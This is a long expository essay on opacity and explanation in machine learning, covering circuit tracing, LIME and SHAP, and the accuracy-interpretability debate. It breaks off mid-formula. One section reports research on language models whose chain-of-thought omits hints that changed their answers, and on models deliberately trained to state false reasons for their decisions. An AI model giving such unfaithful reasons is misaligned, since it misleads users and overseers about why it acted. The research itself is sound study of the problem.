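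Most of the suspected causes of opacity don't make a model opaque on their own. Small decision trees are nonlinear, and people can follow them easily. Small probabilistic classifiers use continuous values and are still understandable. A variable can also stand for a combination of other variables without causing confusion, as when physicists use mass as shorthand for volume times density. But a decision tree with a million branches is opaque, even though each branch is simple. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity and offers a bold hypothesis: "No small models are inference-opaque." The network with h1 and h2 fits this hypothesis, since a person can understand it with a few minutes' work even though it is nonlinear and its hidden units came without labels.

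Size doesn't explain training-opacity. A network with only two parameters can be training-opaque if its developers didn't record the order in which it received the data, because a different order might have led to different values. But an analyst can calculate any single value in a very large decision tree from the training data. The bank could reduce training-opacity by keeping a complete training history, but that history would be much larger than the model.

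A model can be large and still easy to understand. One that averages a million sensor readings has a million parameters, each equal to one millionth, and anybody can say why it gives the output it does. The difficulty seems to depend on the length of the shortest adequate description, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. Søgaard partly allows for this, noting that some designs need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand, and that small models can often imitate much larger ones. A description can also be hard to find because the same computation can take so many forms. Ten hidden units in one layer can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, so it is hard even to tell from their parameters whether two networks are equivalent.

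### Who needs to know what

Søgaard's definitions refer to experts. Zednik starts from all the people who deal with a system and asks what each of them needs to know. The framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision at three levels. At the computational level, one asks what a system does and why that is appropriate to its surroundings. At the algorithmic level, one asks how it does it, and at the implementational level, where in the physical machinery it happens. Zednik's own example is a loan-scoring system:

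| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | What does it do? | The format of each input, and which output to pass on |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | That 0.794 stands for a high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | Which facts about the applicant raised the score |
| Regulator | Why? | Whether the system links foreign birth with high risk |
| Software engineer | How? | The internal variables between input and output |
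| Hardware engineer | Where? | The components that store and process the data |

Zednik argues that most of these people need to know how the system's inputs and outputs relate to incomes, debts and defaults in the world. They don't need to look inside the system, but the engineer does, and may find categories that no one programmed. For instance, the network might combine several details of an applicant's history into a category like "foolhardy" and treat it as a sign of risk.

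The division is less clear for the regulator, who can change the place of birth in a test application and see whether the score changes without knowing how the network works. But the network could infer foreign birth from a combination of other inputs, and then the score might not change. To rule this out, the regulator might have to ask the engineer's question too.

Under Zednik's approach, the loan model can be transparent enough for the teller while remaining inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense. Søgaard's approach has the advantage that a bank can't declare its model transparent just because its customers have stopped asking questions. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds the same division across the literature, with some writers treating opacity as a property of the system and others as a property of the observer's situation. Greif adds that people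 may not know how a model operates or what it represents in the world, and that learning one doesn't necessarily tell them the other. An engineer might know exactly how an internal variable affects the loan score but not what fact about borrowers it tracks.

### Recovering a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer the engineer's question for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it back to well before the current language models. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that the early layers of an image-recognition network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Soon afterwards, others found single neurons in text-processing networks that tracked brackets, quotation marks or line length.

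Zednik describes an experiment that shows how researchers can tell apart two mechanisms that give the same answers. In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network could work out the inner brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and flip signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both methods give −1, but just after the network reads the 3, it should hold −1 under the first method and 6 under the second. Hupkes and colleagues trained small additional networks to read such values from the hidden units, and the readings fitted the running total better. This is good evidence that the information was present, but weaker evidence that the network used it. To show that it did, researchers have to change something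 inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected.

### What circuit tracing accounts for

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a method for doing this in language models. Each layer of such a model usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units do much the same kind of arithmetic as h1 and h2. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for all the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has up to 30 million "features", many of which correspond to concepts that people recognise. Only about a hundred features are active at any token.

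A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The researchers excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was more than 80 per cent confident.

To study a single prompt, they add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP. In the two-input network, suppose a researcher has understood h1, the count, but has missed h2. The partial account predicts outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is right for three of the four inputs. For the last input the researcher adds a correction of −2, and the account now matches the network exactly. But the correction only fixes the output, and it stands in for the part of the mechanism that the researcher hasn't understood.

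The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features, input tokens and corrections (called error nodes) influence one another and the output. In one example, the model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position, and from those to a feature for saying "DAG". The researchers checked graphs like this by strengthening or weakening features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. These checks are necessary because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, two models can produce the same output through different mechanisms.

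A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. By default, the researchers remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Two months later, Anthropic released tools for making such graphs. It says in its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

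*Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) gives newer figures for how much of the influence in these graphs passes through features. Its completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. Its replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that travels from the input to the output without passing through any error node. The best of four transcoder designs scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. An earlier type of design with the same number of active features scored 0.894 and 0.577.

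The large gap between the two scores is expected, because errors accumulate along a path. If 90 per cent of the influence at each step comes from features, the share that has passed through no error nodes after five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

The replacement score measures how much influence passes through features, whether or not anyone knows what those features represent, so a score of 0.617 doesn't mean that people understand 62 per cent of the model. The score can also rise because more features are active. In the same comparison, the design that was worst at reproducing the original MLP outputs came second on replacement. It had 452 active features per token instead of 360, which gave the influence more routes that avoided the error nodes.

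Both scores also leave out what determines where the model attends. The method records what information attention moves from one position to another but takes the choice of positions as given. In the acronym example, the word "National" had little effect in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly by influencing where the model attends. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap with ACC++, a method that identifies the signals that cause an attention head to link one token with another. ACC++ works on the original model, without a replacement model.

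Finding more features isn't always an improvement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), a survey, notes that describing a computation through individual features can break it into very small pieces. A complete list of these pieces could leave a reader in much the same position as the clerk. One proposed alternative is to use larger units that each carry out a whole transformation.

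### Whether "black box" still fits

Some people object that a neural network is no longer a black box, or never was one. Søgaard argues that what happens inside a network when it produces an output is merely "too complex", since a computer could in theory print out every step. Nobody can do this for a doctor's reasoning. Søgaard imagines Mary, a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows, he suspects that they influenced her, and Mary may not know whether they did.

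This is a good argument against treating human decisions as transparent by comparison. It also exposes an ambiguity in Holland Michel's definition, that people "can't see the process". A network's owner can see the process in the sense that someone can see the text of a book in an unfamiliar language. If a black box is a system whose workings the observer doesn't know, a network can still be one to someone who has access to its numbers.

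Circuit tracing gives a stronger reason to object. Researchers can now say roughly how one model arrived at "DAG", and they can test that account by intervening in the model, so it would be wrong to call that computation unknown.

But these accounts cover one prompt at a time, and nobody can list all the prompts a language model might receive. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to find mechanisms that hold across prompts by reading the connections between features directly. This worked for adding small numbers, but elsewhere the connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts. So there is no figure for how much of a whole model's mechanism people have recovered, since the score of 0.617 applies only to individual graphs. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still say of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work".

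The reply that most of the computation is still undescribed is therefore the better supported of the two, as long as it refers to a model's behaviour as a whole. Whether the label "black box" fits a particular behaviour now depends on what researchers have found about it. A review by researchers from five organisations, published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, compares this research to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms that either field studies. Biologists can know in detail how a kidney filters blood while much about the rest of the body remains poorly understood.

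Researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, whose goal is a complete account of the mechanism, from a "pragmatic" one, whose goal is whatever understanding helps with a particular safety task. By the pragmatic standard, researchers could understand a model well enough for that task even if most of its mechanism remained undescribed.

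Who benefits from these methods also depends on who has access to a model's internals. Anyone with the necessary skill can apply Anthropic's tools to popular models whose parameters are public. But if a bank rents a closed model from another company, the bank's engineers can't use these methods to trace a refused loan unless the company gives them that access, even if the methods improve.

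## How a black box differs from an explanation that fails to explain

A bank that can't look inside a rented model can still give reasons to an applicant it refuses. Some methods derive reasons from the model's inputs and outputs alone, and a language model can write its own explanation. Computer scientists call both kinds post-hoc explanations because they come after training.

Whether a model is a black box is a separate question from whether an explanation of it is good. An explanation fails if it leaves out what people need to know, misdescribes the model or is too hard for them to follow.

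Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which each route ends in a verdict, called a leaf. If the tree has 10,000 leaves and is evenly balanced, no application passes through more than 14 questions, since 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and the bank can show every applicant the exact route to the verdict. But if a regulator asks how the bank decides in general, the full set of 10,000 routes is a true and complete explanation that nobody can use. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), the philosopher John Zerilli calls models such as long rule lists intelligible, because an expert can inspect them, but not fathomable, because nobody can take them in all at once. Søgaard would call a large enough tree opaque, though the bank knows exactly how the tree reached its verdict on any single loan.

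A sealed carbon monoxide alarm is the opposite case. Its owner doesn't know how the sensor or the circuit works. According to the manual, four quick beeps mean gas and one beep a minute means a weak battery. If the manual is reliable, the owner knows why the alarm is beeping and what to do, even though the alarm is still a black box.

An explanation can also be false when the model is fully understood. Suppose a clerk scores applicants with a short scorecard that anyone can follow. One applicant loses points for debts, but the clerk writes that the applicant's income was too low. The explanation is clear but false, and knowing more about the scorecard wouldn't have helped, because the clerk already understood it. A language model that gives fluent but false reasons for an answer has both problems, since its users don't know how it reached the answer and its explanation misleads them.

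### How LIME explains one decision

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, show why fidelity is hard to achieve even when every step of the explanation is sound.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain how a model classified an email, for example, LIME goes through these steps:

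1. It describes the email in terms a person can understand, such as a list of the words in it.
2. It makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies close to the original therefore count more.
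5. It looks for a short formula that adds up one number for each of a few words and comes as close as possible to the recorded outputs, taking the weights into account.

The numbers in the formula are the explanation. A large positive number means the word pushed the model towards its answer. LIME doesn't use the model's parameters, so it can be applied to any model. Like Ashby's experimenter, it works only from a record of inputs and outputs.

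Explaining a single prediction can reveal a fault in a model that its accuracy score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the held-back posts correctly. For one post, the explanation method LIME gave high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The model would have done badly on text from other sources.

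Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model, so they aimed only for a good match near the case in question. Even that may fail. If a model labels brownish, sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of important patches will reveal this. If the model's behaviour is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, perhaps no formula that simply adds numbers will fit. LIME can measure the misfit on its altered copies and show it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random creates uncertainty too.

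The width of the neighbourhood matters too. Suppose a model awards an applicant 10 points for supplying both proof of income (a = 1) and proof of address (b = 1), and nothing for one document alone. Its output is 10·a·b. For an applicant with both documents, there are only four possible copies, and the outputs are 10 with both documents and 0 for the other three. If all four copies count equally, the best formula is

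−2.5 + 5a + 5b,

which gives 7.5 for this applicant instead of the true 10. If the copy with neither document counts for almost nothing, the best formula approaches

−10 + 10a + 10b,

which is right for the three nearer copies and gives −10 for the farthest. So each document seems to be worth 5 points or 10, depending on a setting that the applicant will never hear about.

### How SHAP divides the credit

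In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on earlier attempts to apply this method to models and called the result SHAP. In SHAP, the members of the group are the model's input features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which is the output when no features are known.

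To calculate the credits, one starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time and notes how much each changes the output. Since the result can depend on the order, one does this for every possible order and takes the average. For the model 10·a·b, with a baseline of no documents, an applicant with both documents gets these credits:

| Order | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0 | 10 |
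| b first, then a | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The general formula for the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where M is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are already more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the credits. One of Lundberg and Lee's techniques for this fits a formula to altered copies, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the result is the Shapley values.

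SHAP's credits always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, here 10, whereas LIME's first formula reached only 7.5. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature get no credit. Their third requirement is that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive credits that meet all three requirements.

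A second applicant supplies only proof of income. This applicant has heard that each document earned the first applicant 5 points, so expects 5 but gets 0. A new SHAP calculation for the second applicant correctly gives both features zero credit, but this result could not have been predicted from the first explanation. That explanation would have been the same for the model 5a + 5b, which does award 5 points for one document. An explanation of one output can therefore fit several models, just as the record of squares fitted several rules.

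The arithmetic is correct, but the second applicant wanted to know something different. Shapley values share out a difference between two outputs among the model's inputs, and the applicant wanted to know what the model does when one document is missing.

The credits also depend on what it means for a feature to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Lundberg and Lee's proof takes the function v as given, though the choice of v affects the credits. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output for cases that share the known features. Suppose half of all applicants supply each document, independently of the other. The baseline is then the average score, 2.5, and each document gets a credit of 3.75. If instead half of applicants supply both documents and half supply neither, the average is 5, and knowing that an applicant supplied one document is enough to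 predict the full score of 10. Each document then gets 2.5. The same output from the same model can therefore give each document a credit of 5, 3.75 or 2.5.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

The second applicant used an explanation to predict an output. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned this into a general test of fidelity. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

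Selbæk and Hammer compared LIME and SHAP with two methods that draw one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average output when every case is given the same value for that feature. This can create absurd cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid most of these by making only small changes to the value and adding up their effects. LIME and SHAP give each feature a number for a single case, so to get a curve, they sorted the cases by the feature's value, split them into about 20 groups and joined the average numbers from each group.

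To predict the model's output for a new case, they read the height of each curve at that case's value and added the heights. They fitted only the overall level, so clever fitting could not make up for a bad explanation. They compared these predictions with the model's real outputs on held-back data. Their score, R², is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a prediction no better than always giving the model's average output, and negative for anything worse.

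They tried this on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four types of model, including neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees). The scores below are averages over the real datasets. In the last column, Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to get the best match:

| Method | R², curves simply added | R², curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
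| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

LIME gained most from rescaling because its standard fitting procedure shrinks the numbers. Its explanations contained much of the information, but on the wrong scale. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights along each curve, every method scored below zero, which shows that the test responds to the explanation's content.

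SHAP's lead over PDP depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best summary of a model among all those that add one curve per feature. SHAP was indeed 0.005 worse than PDP on the five synthetic designs with independent features, but it was 0.096 better on the real datasets, where features depend on one another.

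The proof also shows how much any such summary must leave out. For the model 10·a·b, with each document supplied independently by half of the applicants, the best sum of curves is −2.5 + 5a + 5b, the same formula LIME found with equal weights. It misses every output by 2.5, so the mean squared error is 6.25. The variance of the outputs is 18.75, so R² is 1 − 6.25/18.75, or two-thirds. The other third of the variance arises because the documents count only together, which a sum of one curve per feature cannot express.

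Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures that other researchers use to grade explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then checked how often each measure ranked the intact version above the damaged one. Choosing at random would be right half the time. Their own score was right in 96.7 per cent of comparisons and an established measure called faithfulness correlation in 98.0 per cent, a difference too small to show which is better. A measure called infidelity, which checks whether the credits predict the effect of small changes to the input, worked well on heavy noise but ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 34.7 per cent of the time.

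Complexity and sparseness did worst, at 32.4 and 34.6 per cent. Both measures give better scores to explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features. Such explanations are easier to read, but noise can also concentrate credit by randomly inflating one feature's share. Someone who chose explanations by these measures would often pick the damaged one.

The rebuilding test has the opposite weakness. A good score rules out a badly unfaithful explanation, but people may still be unable to follow the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could spread its information over forty features, score well, and still be useless to a person.

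### Whether an explanation has to be completely faithful

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation can never have perfect fidelity to a black box. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be equal to it, and people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a person who receives an explanation doesn't know whether their case is one of the wrong ones.

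An explanation can match a model's outputs and still fail to explain the model, because it can rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Rudin would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

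Other explanations contain too little information to be wrong. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical for the same photograph of a dog. They show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not why it ranks one label above the other.

Rudin's argument works well against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but it is less convincing against narrower claims. Suppose the bank reruns a refused application with £2,000 less debt, and the model accepts it. The statement "you would have been accepted with £2,000 less debt" is then exactly true of the model, although the statement is far from a copy of the model.

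In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends explanations like LIME's against a criticism he restates as the "rationalization objection". The objection has three premises: the explanation computes something different from the black box, it doesn't match the black box perfectly, and an explanation with both defects probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both defects.

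The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It falsely assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, but students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases, and scientists know roughly when it stops working. Even the false assumption is informative, because it reflects the fact that attraction between molecules hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar when it greys out the background of a cat photograph. The background may have had a small effect on the output, but treating that effect as zero directs attention to the parts that mattered.

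The comparison holds only if people can find out where the explanation breaks down. This is often easier with a black box than with a gas, because anyone who can run the model can try new inputs. Running it once with one document would have revealed the problem with the credits of 5 and 5. An applicant who receives only a letter can't run the model, so Rudin's worry remains for that person. Fleisher also concedes that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important for the same output, and that well-supported uses of such methods may still be rare. But Fleisher claims that nothing in principle prevents them from giving real understanding.

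Zerilli sets a lower standard for explanations meant to help people judge whether a decision was justified. In many cases, Zerilli argues, an explanation is good enough if it is brief and predicts the system's behaviour at least as well as the reasons officials give predict theirs. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded most members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. This is far from a full account of the network, but it is enough for people to see that the reason is a bad one.

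For a tool of this kind, Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race would be misleading if race was not among the inputs, but would still find it valuable if it predicted the scores well. Such an explanation might help a researcher who wants to know how scores differ between groups. But a defendant who wants to challenge a score needs to know which entries in the file produced it, and race wasn't one of them. Zerilli also recognises that brevity and predictive accuracy can conflict. If dozens of features contribute equally, a short list of them won't predict the output.

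Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view. On the real datasets where the models sorted cases into two classes, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.895 for the predictors rebuilt from SHAP, and 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the data. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its extra accuracy and is nearly as informative as the additive model. But AUC measures how well each predictor ranks real outcomes. Two predictors can do that about equally well and still disagree about particular people, so the R² of 0.798 is a better guide to how closely the explanation matches the black box. By that measure, the explanation fails to account for about a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs.

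### When a language model gives its own reasons

Zerilli assumes that systems for scoring prisoners or loans are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. A separate method produces these systems' explanations, whereas a language model writes its own. The model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

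Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers can ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular option. If the model switches to that option but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer, though each statement in it may still be true.

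Such omissions are common. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. The same paper reports that these models are still more faithful than models without such training. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one comparison behind that finding covered three reasoning models and used only hints that invited the model to agree with the user. Hint tests also reveal little about questions without a hint, where researchers don't know in advance what should appear in the reasoning.

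Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several: asking for an answer without any reasoning, rephrasing the reasoning, replacing it with meaningless filler, and inserting a mistake. Suppose a model works out that three tickets at £12 cost £36, and a researcher changes the 36 to 46 before the model gives its final answer. If the model still answers £36, the answer did not depend on that line.

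By this standard, some reasoning is just for show. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues from the same year, in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers in one step has to write down intermediate results, which it then uses.

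But text that affects an answer may not accurately describe how the model reached it. Levy and colleagues, also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, suggest treating a chain of thought as part of the model's working state that is stored outside the model. Like a person's scratch paper, the text can be useful to the model that writes it whether or not anyone else would understand it correctly.

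*Position* (2026), which proposes training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test closer to what a reader of the reasoning wants to know. If the model's stated reason is that an applicant's debts were decisive, researchers change the debts and see whether the decision changes as that reason implies. The second applicant could have checked the credits of 5 and 5 in the same way.

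### Models trained to give false reasons

Researchers usually don't know the true reason for an ordinary language model's answer, so they can't simply compare it with the reason the model gives. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by supplying the reason themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden rules when giving yes-or-no answers about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each case had ten fields, and each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of them.

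Some of the models learned to add a short, truthful reason after the yes-or-no answer. Others learned to give a reason based on a different rule that shared no fields with the real one. For instance, a model might decide by the level of oversight but give the user's authorisation status as its reason. A third group was not trained to give reasons.

These groups separate the two kinds of failure. All the models have the same design and follow the same kind of rules, and nobody knows the steps any of them takes to compute its answers. In that sense, a model that gives true reasons is as much a black box as one that gives false reasons.

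To measure what the reasons were worth, Zhong and colleagues gave another AI system ten of a model's decisions and asked it to work out the rule and predict the model's other decisions. Sometimes the system also saw the model's stated reasons, or the output of a tool that examines the model's internals. It predicted these percentages of decisions correctly:

| What the predictor saw | Models with true reasons | Models with no training in reasons | Models with false reasons |
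|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

True reasons raised accuracy by almost 9 points, more than any tool did. False reasons lowered it by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. They did influence the predictor, though, because when it guessed at the rule, it named the misleading fields more often than chance would explain. The damage may have been small because the predictor could compare the stated reasons with ten real decisions, which someone who receives a single decision and a single reason can't do.

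Relevance patching, which estimates how much each field influenced the model's yes-or-no decision, helped whether the stated reasons were true, false or missing. Circuit tracing, the method that recovered the steps behind "DAG", gave no reliable benefit. When Zhong and colleagues analyzed several of the tools in the car scenario, they found that the output of the less useful ones depended mostly on which field was being examined, and hardly at all on whether the model used that field in its decision.

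The experiment can't show how often ordinary models give false reasons, because training caused its models to give them. It also used a model with only about two billion parameters and rules much simpler than most real decisions. Even so, the rules were often hard to recover. When a rule used four fields and the model had no training in giving reasons, the predictor was right only 57 to 61 per cent of the time with any of the tools, not much better than guessing.

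## The argument over whether accuracy costs interpretability

The appeal of interpretable models, such as short decision trees and scorecards, is that people can read the steps for themselves instead of relying on someone else's account of them. The usual objection is that these models are less accurate, so a bank that replaced its neural network with a scorecard would make worse predictions. Computer scientists disagree about whether this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists, though many people believe it does.

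### Three claims about the trade-off

People use the phrase for three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the best model in a simple class is less accurate than the best model in a richer class. Suppose a bank may use any decision tree with up to eight leaves, while its rival may use a tree of any size. The rival could choose any tree the bank could, so the rival's best tree must be at least as accurate. In general, if one class contains all the models in another, its lowest error can't be higher than the other's. But the two errors may be equal, and neither lender is sure to find its best tree from a limited number of past loans.

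Another claim is that, in practice, opaque models are usually more accurate than interpretable ones. Only measurements can settle this, and the results depend on how much effort people put into the interpretable models.

The strongest claim is that no interpretable model can match a given black box. "Match" could mean that the interpretable model is right as often as the black box, or that it gives the same output in every case. These are different because two models can be equally accurate and still give different outputs for many people.

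### Breiman's Occam dilemma

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Both start with data from nature, which Breiman pictured as a black box that takes in x and puts out y. One culture assumes a form for what is inside the box, often a linear equation, and estimates its coefficients. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts y well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too much on the first approach.

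Breiman had helped develop CART, a 1984 method for growing decision trees, and knew how persuasive a tree could be. In a study of delays in criminal trials, he showed a large tree to a group of Colorado judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. As Breiman was leaving, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was dragging its feet.

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow perhaps 100 trees with some randomness and let them vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. Forests made fewer errors than single CART trees on all ten datasets in his comparison, though the gap was 10.9 percentage points for handwritten digits and only 1.1 for diabetes. He concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this the Occam dilemma,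 after the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

### The DARPA chart

Fifteen years later, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited proposals for a research programme on the problem. It described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, on the evidence that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, while decision trees are easier to explain but less accurate. This evidence is about the models people build and doesn't show that the tension is inherent.

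DARPA also illustrated the idea with a chart of learning performance against explainability. In his slides, the programme's manager, David Gunning, labelled one curve "Today" and another "Tomorrow" to show the hope that new techniques would improve both.

Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She adds that even with data, it would be unfair to conclude that interpretable models are less accurate by comparing CART from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Gunning's slides do label the explainability axis "notional", so DARPA wasn't presenting it as a measurement. But Rudin's main worry is that researchers who take the trade-off for granted may never try to build an interpretable model.

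Rudin's experience on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid was different. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that power engineers helped to find the problems because they could comment on a simple model. In such a project, interpretability can increase accuracy. An opaque model trained on the corrected data might also gain, but people might not have found the errors without the simple one.

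### Many good models

Rudin's theoretical case against the Occam dilemma starts from another idea in Breiman's paper. Breiman used "Rashomon effect" to describe many different models fitting the same dataset about equally well, after the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of the same crime. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear equation. Usually, many of these equations have an error within 1 per cent of the best one's, yet they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

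Different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman saw this as a problem for statisticians who try to describe how nature produces the data, because two statisticians could each fit the data well and reach opposite conclusions. Rudin argues that it also "nullifies" the Occam dilemma, the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. If many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are likely to be simple.

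In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several types of model on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, and the models had similar accuracy. To see how much each one relied on a given feature, they scrambled that feature's values. Scrambling a measure of how heavily people used their revolving credit raised the error of a logistic regression, a type of linear model, by 23 per cent, but had no measurable effect on an additive model.

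The formal argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is close to the lowest. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

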